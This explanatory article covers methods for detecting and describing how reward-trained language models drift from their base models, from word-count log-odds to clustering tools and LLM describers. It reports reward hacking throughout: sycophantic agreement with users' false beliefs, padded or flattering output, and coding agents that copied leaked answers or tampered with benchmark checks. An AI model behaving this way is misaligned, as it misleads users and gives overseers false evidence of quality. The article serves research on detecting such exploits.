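# Describing in plain language how a reward-optimized model's outputs differ from the original model's

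## What is being compared, and why put the difference into words?

Developers of chat assistants train their language models in stages, and one of the later stages uses an automatic score in place of human approval. The model writes answers, a second model grades them, and training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. This changes how the model writes, partly in ways the developers wanted and partly in ways that exploit errors in the grading. Some tools now compare outputs from before and after training and describe the differences in ordinary sentences, such as "the trained model praises the user more often".

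### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it tries, a *policy* is whatever chooses the next action. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for a prompt x. The *base policy*, π₀, is the model before the training in question. It has usually been trained to follow instructions already, rather than only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this instruction training as the first step of the standard recipe, followed by collecting human preferences and optimizing against them.

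Nobody can grade by hand every output that training generates, so developers build a *reward model*. People (or another AI) look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each output a number r(x,y), so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)]))

A one-point gap therefore means a predicted 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring output. Only the gaps between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them.

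A policy that chases this score alone can end up producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are guesses. Most developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, which makes the full reward

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The penalty is about 2.3β points for an output that is ten times as likely under the trained policy as under the base policy. The average of the logarithm in this formula over the trained policy's outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

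### Summaries that went wrong in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied this recipe to Reddit posts. Their base policy was a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation.

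To test the effect of stronger optimization, the team then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and at the highest levels the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

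The paper's appendix prints samples from one of the extreme policies beside the human-written summaries of the same posts. A man of 28 who would like to learn gymnastics becomes a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Nearly every sample follows one template: an accusation of stubbornness or something like it, three question marks in mid-sentence, a clause about things "negatively effecting" the writer's life, some swearing about a "policy", and a closing "pls halp". Summaries about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a work computer all mention a reasonable compromise offer, which appears in none of the matching human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues called the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still faithful to the rough gist of the post. (The table of these samples has no column for the base policy, so strictly it contrasts the overoptimized policy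 with people and not with its own starting point.)

This is *overoptimization*, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

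A strong enough KL penalty can prevent this, but it can also lower final quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. With a single ordinary reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and final quality dropped markedly. Taking the lowest score from five reward models let them cut β to 0.01 with no notable loss. The problem has persisted despite such remedies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on a composite reward that learned to search a lot and to produce citations that looked well grounded. Its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward rose to about 0.50.

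### What the penalty and the score do to one feature

Suppose that training found the best possible policy under the KL penalty. That policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The optimal policy π* gives each output its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. Lambert gives the full derivation, which shows that the average penalized reward of any policy π equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy has an average penalized reward as high as that of π*.

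Now take a feature that an output either has or lacks, such as opening with praise for the user, and let p be its rate among base outputs for a given prompt. Under π*, the outputs with the feature carry a total weight of p times their average value of exp(r/β). The outputs without it carry (1 − p) times their own average. Suppose the feature adds δ to the score and all else is equal, meaning that the two groups have the same spread of scores apart from that shift. The first average is then exactly exp(δ/β) times the second. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the normalizing constant and leaves

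new odds = old odds × exp(δ/β)

A feature found in 5% of the base model's outputs has odds of 0.053. With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the feature's frequency to 28% of outputs. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148, which raises it to 89%.

| Rate in base outputs | Extra score δ | Rate at β = 0.5 | Rate at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 28% | 89% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 7% | 13% |
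| 0.1% | 1 | 0.7% | 13% |

As the bottom row shows, a habit that appears in one in a thousand base outputs can appear in one in eight after training. Someone reading the base policy's outputs would probably never see it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version without the all-else-equal assumption. It replaces exp(δ/β) with the average of exp(r/β) over outputs that have the feature, divided by the average over outputs that lack it. When β is small, a few outputs with very high scores can dominate an average, so a feature may become more common even though outputs with it typically score no better than the rest.

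Real training only approximates π*, because the policy has limited capacity, the run is finite, and the algorithm learns only from outputs the policy samples. Some evidence supports the predicted direction of change. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues measured whether reward models scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction. They then drew several outputs per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a substitute for training that takes less compute. Agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others.

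The odds rule is a guide to the direction in which strong optimization shifts outputs, but it is a poor forecast of what a given run will contain, including the size and timing of any shift, so somebody has to look at the outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose which features to reward. One language model graded outputs against a written rubric, a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected the chosen feature, and a small policy was trained on the sum. In six of eight runs the policy took up the feature, and the total score climbed while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to produce it by chance. Under the odds rule, a rewarded feature with any base rate above zero should have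 become more common. The timing also varied widely even though the bonus was the same in every run, with the exploit taking hold at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another.

### Why numbers and casual reading fall short

A *describer* is any system that takes both policies' outputs to the same prompts and describes in words how they differ. Its sentences should be true and readable, but each is called a *hypothesis* because it may be wrong. A good hypothesis for the 2020 policy would be "the trained policy ends its summaries with a misspelled plea for help."

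Training already produces numbers, but they can be the same for a good change in the outputs as for a bad one. Consider two imaginary policies. In the first, training has raised the share of outputs that flatter the user from 5% to 28%. In the second, it has raised the share that include a needed safety warning, also from 5% to 28%, and δ is 1 in both cases. If nothing else changed, each policy's average score rises by 0.23 and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.28, although only the second policy is worth having.

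Adding a benchmark helps if it is sensitive to the change in the model's behaviour. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy learned to praise its own answers. Its score on a strict test of instruction-following dropped from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by another language model, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. Even the strict test measured only the size of the damage, and a written description is needed to report that the policy had started praising itself.

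Reading samples is enough to catch extreme changes such as "pls halp", but developers try to stop well before that stage, and milder shifts are hard to see. Suppose a feature goes from 5% of outputs to 13%. In twenty outputs from each policy, a reader would expect to see it once from the original and two or three times from the optimized one, which is too small a difference to establish a shift. By the usual sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the shift takes roughly 200 outputs from each policy, even if the reader already knows what to count. A reader who doesn't know must track dozens of candidate features at once.

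Readers also disagree about borderline cases. In the planted-feature study, five authors independently rated whether 120 outputs showed the planted habit not at all, weakly or strongly, with a definition of the habit in front of them. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the outputs.

### Improvement, drift and exploit

A true hypothesis may describe any of three things, and the wording will often be the same for all of them.

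The description may identify a real improvement, where the reward model favors a feature that does make the outputs better. For example, the clearest gain that labelers saw in the successful summarization policies of 2020 was better coverage of the original post.

The description may include harmless drift, a change that barely affects quality. A policy might come to favour one synonym over another because the word appeared alongside features that earned reward, or by chance in a finite training run. Drift can be conspicuous, and a describer that ranks differences by visibility will then put it near the top.

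A hypothesis may also describe an *exploit*, a feature that the reward model scores higher than it deserves and that the policy has learned to produce. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace exploits to the compression of many human values into one number. That number still reflects surface traits that tend to accompany good answers, and padding an answer is easier than improving it. They list verbosity, flattery, inflated politeness and formatting among the common results. Agreement with false beliefs is an especially clear example because it deserves a penalty, yet Shapira and colleagues found that reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on about 30% to 40% of the prompts they tested.

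A single feature can be partly an improvement and partly an exploit, as length was in the summarization work. A somewhat longer summary can cover more of a post, so part of the growth in length was legitimate. But when labelers made small edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that length accounted for about a third of their larger policy's advantage over the imitation-trained model. "The trained policy writes longer summaries" is therefore a true and useful description, but separating the improvement from the exploit takes evidence from outside the text about how much the reward model rewards length, how much careful people value it, and whether the reward caused the change.

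### Which comparisons supply the evidence

The ideal test would give a describer a base policy and an overoptimized policy trained from it, with the exploits known in advance. Much of the evidence comes from similar comparisons, some of which are more relevant to this ideal than others.

Some studies compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Because the two share a starting point, the fine-tuning must have caused any systematic difference, but it often consisted of imitating examples, with no reward model to exploit. In some of these cases, researchers deliberately instil a known behaviour so that they can score the describer's answer; such a model is called a *model organism*. Other studies compare successive releases of a commercial model. The developer may have changed the data, the size of the network and several stages of training all at once, so it is hard to tell from a correct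 description of the difference which change produced it.

Comparisons of early and late outputs within a single reward-training run come closest to the ideal, with the early outputs standing in for the base policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to make this comparison in their planted-feature runs. It receives prompts, outputs and total scores from across the run, but not the separate rubric score or any hint of the planted feature, and it must say when an exploit began and give evidence. They argue that the contrast over time is essential because a single late output can look fluent. Their exploits were artificial, though, with one planted feature per run, whereas an ordinary reward model has many errors mixed together, and nobody knows what they all are.

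## What can word counts and clustering show?

The easiest way to compare two models is to collect their outputs on the same prompts and count things. A script can search a hundred thousand outputs in minutes, so it can handle samples too large for a person to read. Choosing what to count is harder, and the methods differ mostly in how much of that choice a person makes.

### Lengths and simple patterns

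Output length is a natural first measurement because reward models often overvalue it. The whole distribution is more informative than the average, since a 50-word increase in the average could mean that every answer is a little longer or that one in ten now has a 500-word appendix. After length, a line of code can check whether an output contains a heading, table, bulleted list or emoji, and which words it opens with.

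Sometimes that is enough to expose an exploit. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to name emotions. The score compared its words with a reference list and disregarded synonyms, so extra guesses could only help. The outputs grew long and filled up with emotion words. In response, the developers shrank the reward for surplus labels. Under one version of their penalty, an answer with three labels too many keeps a quarter of its accuracy score. (The reward was a formula and not a learned reward model, which makes the flaw easier to find than most.)

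A habit that a model loses in training can be as informative as one it gains. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 and none for Meta's Llama models. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B does use them, at 0.49 per 1,000 words, but the instruction-tuned version does not. The paper attributes these differences to training on human feedback, but the counts can't establish this, because models from different companies differ in many ways and Meta's post-training involved more than human feedback.

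A person listing patterns can only include those they think of. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write the list. The model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that each program matches its description. The programs then run on the whole dataset, and a pattern is kept if it is significantly more common under one label than another in both the discovery data and a held-out portion.

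To compare two policies, the label would be the policy that wrote the output. Ravuru and Srivastava instead applied the method to RewardBench2, a benchmark of preference data, where the labels are "chosen" and "rejected". Some of the patterns it recovered:

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
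| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Safety | Words of apology | chosen | 25.5 |

The paper presents the length and format results as a rediscovery of known reward-model biases, but in the Focus data, long and bulleted answers were mostly the rejected ones. A reward model that learned this shortcut would push a policy toward short, plain answers, the reverse of the familiar exploit. In the precise instruction-following data, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. Either that data has no surface shortcuts or one-line programs cannot express them.

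A model also may not learn every shortcut in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older text classifiers, though no reward models, by rewriting inputs to remove a pattern and measuring how much the predictions changed. Nine of ten patterns affected one classifier and six affected the other. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, affected neither, although that test had only 27 usable examples.

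### Ranking every word

A comparison of single words can cover the whole vocabulary without anyone choosing a list first, but the words then have to be ranked. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared ways of doing this using speeches on abortion by Democratic and Republican senators. When they ranked words by the difference in each party's rate of use, "to" and "the" came top, because very common words show the largest chance fluctuations. Ranking by ratio promoted obscure words that one party had used a few times and the other never.

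Their remedy has two parts. A *Dirichlet prior* adds a few imaginary occurrences of every word to both sides, which keeps ratios finite. Dividing by the standard error then marks down words with little evidence behind them. Let y₁ and y₀ be a word's counts in the trained and base policies' outputs, n₁ and n₀ the total numbers of words, a the imaginary occurrences of this word, and A the imaginary occurrences of all words together. The weighted log-odds are

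δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₀ + a) / (n₀ + A − y₀ − a)]

and the score used for ranking is

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₀ + a)]

Suppose each model has produced 100,000 words, and the prior consists of 1,000 imaginary word occurrences in roughly the proportions of ordinary text, with 50 for "the", 0.6 for "absolutely" and 0.02 for "kumquat".

| Word | Base count | Trained count | Difference | δ | z |
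|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 5,150 | 150 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| absolutely | 30 | 90 | 60 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| kumquat | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5.30 | 0.7 |

"The" ranks first by raw difference, and "kumquat" ranks first by log-odds. Only the z-score ranks "absolutely" first. Its frequency tripled, a change that is both large and well supported by the data.

When Monroe and colleagues used a prior that added the same small amount to every word's count, "the" and "of" still ranked too high, so they recommend a stronger prior based on ordinary usage. The formula also treats each word as an independent draw, but words come in bursts, so a single answer about kumquats could supply all four mentions. Counting how many outputs contain a word, instead of how many times it occurs, removes most of this problem.

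### From a word count to a reward signal

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used a word count to trace its models' frequent metaphors about goblins and gremlins back to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

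That comparison was between successive releases, so it could not identify the cause, and the numbers did not look alarming at the time. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, staff broke the counts down by setting. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other users' responses. Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

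Training applied this reward only alongside the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and pointed to a feedback loop in which fine-tuning on the model's own outputs can reinforce such habits. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

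Most of the evidence here came from simple counts, but the investigation depended on somebody noticing the word first. A log-odds ranking over the whole vocabulary might have flagged it sooner. Someone would still have had to read the outputs to tell tics from legitimate uses. The later search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

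### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

A classifier takes over more of the choosing. It learns from labelled outputs of both policies and then guesses which policy wrote new ones. If the test set contains equal numbers from each, the best possible classifier has accuracy

½ + D/2

where D is the total variation distance between the policies, meaning the largest gap in frequency that any yes-or-no feature could show. A feature that rises from 5% to 28% of outputs supports an accuracy of 61.5% on its own. A dangerous behaviour that appears in 1% of the trained policy's outputs, and never in the base policy's, supports only 50.5%. Accuracy therefore measures how much of the output has changed, and a rare, serious exploit can hide behind a score close to guessing.

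In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model produced a text, using 10,000 outputs from each model. With chatbots from five companies, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the test closest to a before-and-after comparison, a classifier distinguished the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. A model that was already instruction-tuned before reward training should be harder to distinguish from its reward-trained version. As a check, they also compared outputs from the same model under different sampling settings, and accuracy never exceeded 60%.

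A method can detect a difference accurately without describing it. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) criticize research on shifting data in general for concentrating on detecting changes when the people responsible need to understand them. One of their remedies is to show representative examples that are more common in one dataset than the other.

Another method is to use a classifier simple enough for people to interpret. Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases, giving each a weight for or against each model. It reached 85.5% accuracy in telling the five chatbots apart. The words and phrases with the largest weights for ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and those for Claude included "according to" and "based on".

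Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers this way because a classifier predicts party from words, whereas a senator's party is already known and the question is how it affects word choice. The same objection applies to comparing two policies, since we already know which one wrote each output. A classifier can also miss real differences if a few are enough to tell the outputs apart, and Sun and colleagues showed that their models left many overlapping clues. Accuracy on the five chatbots was still 88.9% after they removed punctuation and shuffled the words, 73.1% when they kept only the formatting marks, and about 50% with only the first token of each answer. The most heavily weighted phrases are therefore useful for forming hypotheses, but they shouldn't be treated as a full list of what changed.

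### Grouping outputs by meaning

Word counts don't capture the similarity between "check the previous version" and "look up the earlier draft". *Clustering* is meant to group such phrases together. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and an algorithm then groups outputs whose lists are similar. If a group holds 2% of the base policy's outputs and 15% of the trained policy's, it is a candidate difference, and someone can read a few of its outputs to work out what they share.

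Clustering tends to group outputs by topic, which makes it hard to see changes in behaviour that cut across topics. Both models answered the same prompts, so the clusters for cookery and tax law each contain about equal shares of outputs from the two models, and any such change is spread thinly across all the clusters.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, get round this by summarizing everything first. Their tool compares AI agents, which work through a task by taking actions such as running a command or editing a file. It proceeds in five steps:

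1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours close, lays the summaries out as points on a flat map.
4. For each group of agents, the tool estimates how densely its points fill every part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
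5. A person reads actions from the places where the remainder is large.

The density difference for group g at point p of the map is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] · Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h

where f_g is the estimated density of group g and K is the number of groups. To estimate a density, the tool puts a small smooth bump on every point and adds the bumps up. With two policies, the formula reduces to the trained policy's density minus the base policy's.

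Hodoscope can rank unread actions for reviewers. It scores each one by its distance to the nearest action already selected, multiplied by a weight that rises with Δ. The weight favours regions where the group stands out, and the distance keeps reviewers from reading near-copies of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on three collections of coding-agent records with over 63,000 actions in total. Two collections compared different models on the same benchmark, and the third compared one model's behaviour on ordinary tasks with its behaviour on tasks that had no honest solution. In each collection, they used the map to find agents that avoided solving the task, either by copying answers the benchmark had left accessible or by tampering with its checks. One of the loopholes was new, and after the benchmark's maintainers closed it, the worst-affected model's score fell from 50.0%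 to 18.8%.

To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for recognizing the misbehaviour and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first instance. They also removed or replaced parts of the pipeline. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations where the paper reports them.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
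|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| No summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

The headline saving of 6 to 23 times comes from comparing the first row with the last. On Commit0, this means reading one action instead of six, which is too small a saving to justify building a tool. The larger savings are more useful. Cheaper models did about as well, which suggests that the design matters more than the quality of the models it uses.

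The second row fits the theory less well. Comparing groups is the central idea, yet removing the comparison made almost no difference on two of the three collections, where the misbehaviour formed a dense clump that a reviewer would have reached anyway. The comparison did help on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour. An exploit early in training would probably look more like that case.

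HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, did worse than Hodoscope on all three, even though the team used the correct answers to tune it. The team ranked actions by how poorly each one fit the other groups' clusters, and an unusual action that happens once can fit as poorly as one that a group repeats often.

None of these collections compares a base policy with the same policy after reward training. The method should work for that comparison, but two of its limits would still apply. An exploit that the base policy already shows at the same rate won't stand out, because the densities cancel. A behaviour found in only a handful of records may never form a visible cluster.

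*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups single words in context instead of whole actions. It also uses the probability that each of two models gives to every word in a fixed collection of documents, which outputs alone do not provide. The method represents each word with 768 numbers for its context plus the two probabilities, which it scales up so that the context does not outweigh them. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these lists of numbers into many features with few active at once, then finds kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other. A language model gives each kind a label, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements.

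In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version, this method produced 26 features. The chat version was better on 17 of them, although it was worse at predicting the documents overall. Across two model families, the post-trained versions did better on conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions.

But the documents are ordinary text from the web, books and code, and a model may predict a phrase well without often writing it. Tjuatja and Neubig checked this by letting two models write freely and counting eight strings that the features had identified. Six differed significantly in frequency, in the expected direction. The two models came from different families, and the strings were things like tabs and commas, so the check is only modest evidence of how post-training changes a model's writing.

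### Differences with no fixed wording

Suppose the imaginary policy from earlier, whose share of flattering outputs rose from 5% to 28%, has a hundred equally common ways to flatter. Some, such as "What a thoughtful question" and "few people would have spotted that", have no words in common. In 1,000 outputs from each policy, the number of flattering outputs rises from 50 before training to 280 after, but a given phrasing goes from about 0.5 occurrences to 2.8, for a z of roughly 1.1. No single phrase would stand out in the ranking.

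Paraphrase causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. When Sun and colleagues had another model reword the five chatbots' answers, a classifier trained on the reworded text still identified the source 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% when the answers were translated into Chinese, and 58.1% even when they were reduced to one-paragraph summaries. Much of the difference between these models therefore remains after nearly every word is replaced, and cannot be captured in a list of English phrases. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that UNMASK has a similar limit, because a one-line program cannot test for a topic or a style.

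Clustering handles rewording better than word counts do, but it can only find differences that the summaries keep. Hodoscope's summaries are meant to state the purpose of an action and to be nearly identical for actions that do the same thing. For chat answers, summaries like these would leave out a flattering opening along with the rest of the phrasing. Someone could ask for summaries of tone instead, but they would first have to suspect that the tone had changed. Even then, the result is a region on a map, and a person or a language model has to read the examples and describe what they have in common.

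A language model that reads outputs one at a time can miss what a comparison makes obvious. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a single action that exploited one of the loopholes, and it rated the action as routine until they added a report describing the problem. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested the effect of context systematically. They had a language model write 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them clean and the rest containing some exploit, and had software engineers check them. Detectors then looked for exploits in one record at a time or in batches of five or ten. (The paper calls the batches clusters, but they are simply records shown together.)

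GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on single records and 63% in batches. The score is the average of F1, which combines precision and recall, across clean and exploiting records. A detector that called everything clean would score about 33%. The models date from January 2026, so the gain from batching is a better guide than the scores themselves. Most of the improvement in identifying the kind of exploit came from going from one record to five. Identification also improved as the clean share of a batch rose from 25% to 90%, which suggests giving a describer many base outputs to compare with each trained one.

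The sessions were synthetic, and the batches mixed clean and exploiting records rather than contrasting two policies. Even when comparing records, detectors identified only mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, fairly reliably, with scores between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that depended on intent or context, including manipulation of style. When the user had accepted a bad solution, the detectors often treated that as evidence that nothing was wrong.

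## How does a language model turn two sets of outputs into a list of differences?

The simplest approach is to paste some outputs from each policy into a prompt and ask a language model what changed. The answer may be wrong, because a model that has read only a handful of outputs can describe a plausible difference whether or not the policies differ. Most describers therefore have a *proposer* model read a small sample from each policy and write many hypotheses, then have a judge check each one against many more outputs. The system keeps the hypotheses that those outputs support.

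Three systems from 2022 to 2024 established this propose-then-check design. Their scores are mainly of historical interest because they were obtained with models that are now several generations old, but newer tools still follow most of the same steps.

### Treating a sentence as a classifier

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) treated the search for a description as training a classifier, except that the classifier had to be a short English phrase s, such as "is more positive". Take a text x₁ from one set and x₀ from the other, and let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 if they would not. The phrase's score is its classification accuracy,

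CA(s) = average of h(x₁, x₀) over random pairs

The best description is the phrase with the highest score. Nobody can try every phrase, and paying people to rate thousands of pairs for each one would cost too much, so the system approximates the search in four steps:

1. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. The system draws sample texts from the 5% that this classifier places most confidently, then from the top 20%, then from everything.
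2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how one group compares with the other. Ten random draws at each of the three levels, with two completions per draw, give 60 hypotheses.
3. A question-answering model acts as the judge. For each hypothesis it looks at 400 random pairs and answers whether one text fits the phrase better than the other.
4. The system ranks the hypotheses by estimated accuracy and returns the top five.

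The method starts by choosing distinctive texts because GPT-3's short prompt limited it to five. If a policy flatters users in 13% of its outputs, a random sample of five has about a 50% chance of containing no flattery. Choosing distinctive texts makes it more likely that the proposer is shown the change, but it also favours changes that are easiest for a classifier to detect.

The judge answers each question twice, with the texts in both orders. Writing J = 1 for "yes" and J = 0 for "no", the estimate for a pair is

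ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ · [J(x₁, x₀) − J(x₀, x₁) + 1]

If the judge outputs yes only when x₁ comes first, the pair counts as 1. If it outputs yes in both orders, perhaps because of a bias toward whichever text comes first, the answers cancel and the pair counts as ½, the same as a tie.

As with the classifiers described earlier, even a perfect description of a rare change scores only slightly above 50%. This ranking therefore puts common changes ahead of rare ones, no matter how serious the rare ones are.

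Neither the proposer nor the judge had been trained for its task, so the team fine-tuned both. To make the training data, they wrote 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 generate texts to fit them, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They then tested the system on 54 datasets whose texts fall into two classes, comparing its descriptions with ones that people had already written. The team rated how well they matched without knowing which version of the system had produced each of the system's descriptions.

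| Version | One of the top five was close to a human description | The top one was close |
|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter proposer alone | 7% | 6% |
| With the judge | 31% | 20% |
| With the judge and a fine-tuned proposer | 61% | 44% |
| The same with a 175-billion-parameter proposer | 76% | 59% |

Adding the judge quadrupled the weak proposer's success rate. The team did not test how much the judge helped once the proposer was fine-tuned, but they noticed that even the fine-tuned proposer sometimes wrote hypotheses unrelated to the texts, and that the judge helped remove these hypotheses.

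Some of the apparent failures came from inaccurate human descriptions. One dataset supposedly separated objective from subjective sentences. The system described the objective ones as plot summaries of films and the subjective ones as film reviews, and the raters marked both answers as unrelated to the official labels. Zhong, Snell and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences did come from plot summaries and review snippets. In other cases, the system itself failed. For a set of questions asking about an entity, the best of its five descriptions was that the text contained a word rhyming with "tree".

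### Telling the proposer what matters

Two large collections of text differ in many ways, but the person comparing them usually cares about only a few. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents D5, a system that lets the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from patients' own reports. D5 puts this goal in the proposer's prompt along with up to 25 texts from each side. It picks the texts so that no single word is much more common on one side, because a word count could find that sort of difference.

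D5 also changed the judge's task. The judge reads one text at a time and estimates T(h, x), its certainty from 0 to 1 that hypothesis h is true of text x. The *validity* of the hypothesis is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over set A − average of T(h, x) over set B

For the earlier policy whose flattery rose from 5% to 28%, V is 0.23, which is easier to interpret than an accuracy of 61.5%. But a hypothesis must now make sense for a single text, so a language model rewrites "sounds happier than those from Group B" as "sounds happy". The rewrite can lose information. If every answer grows by a fifth, "is longer" describes the change well, but "is long" may be true of nearly as many base outputs as trained ones.

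When 60 hypotheses are tested on the same sample, the best score is partly due to luck. D5 therefore splits each collection in half. It proposes hypotheses and runs the automatic judge on the *exploration* half, discarding any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It does not use the *validation* half, so that people can check the remaining hypotheses on held-out data.

To test whether stating the goal helps, the team generated 300 problems in which the two sets differed in two ways. For example, every text in one set might be in English and every text in the other in French, while 60% to 100% of the first set was about sport and the same share of the second was about art. If the goal was to compare topics, the language difference was a distraction, and it was more noticeable than the topic difference. The table shows how often the system's top hypothesis was equivalent to the right answer.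 Without a judge, the system picked a hypothesis at random.

| Proposer | Goal and judge | Judge only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Under looser scoring that also counted similar answers, GPT-4 with a judge reached 53% with the goal and 43% without it. The goal also helped on 100 realistic problems, where three of the researchers rated 79% of hypotheses as relevant when the proposer was given the goal and 52% when it was not.

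The same problem could easily arise with an overoptimized policy, where the proposer reports a large change in length or formatting and misses a smaller change in honesty. A goal such as "find changes in how the policy responds to the user's opinions" might prevent this, but someone has to suspect the right area first, and a narrow goal could make the proposer miss an exploit nobody expected.

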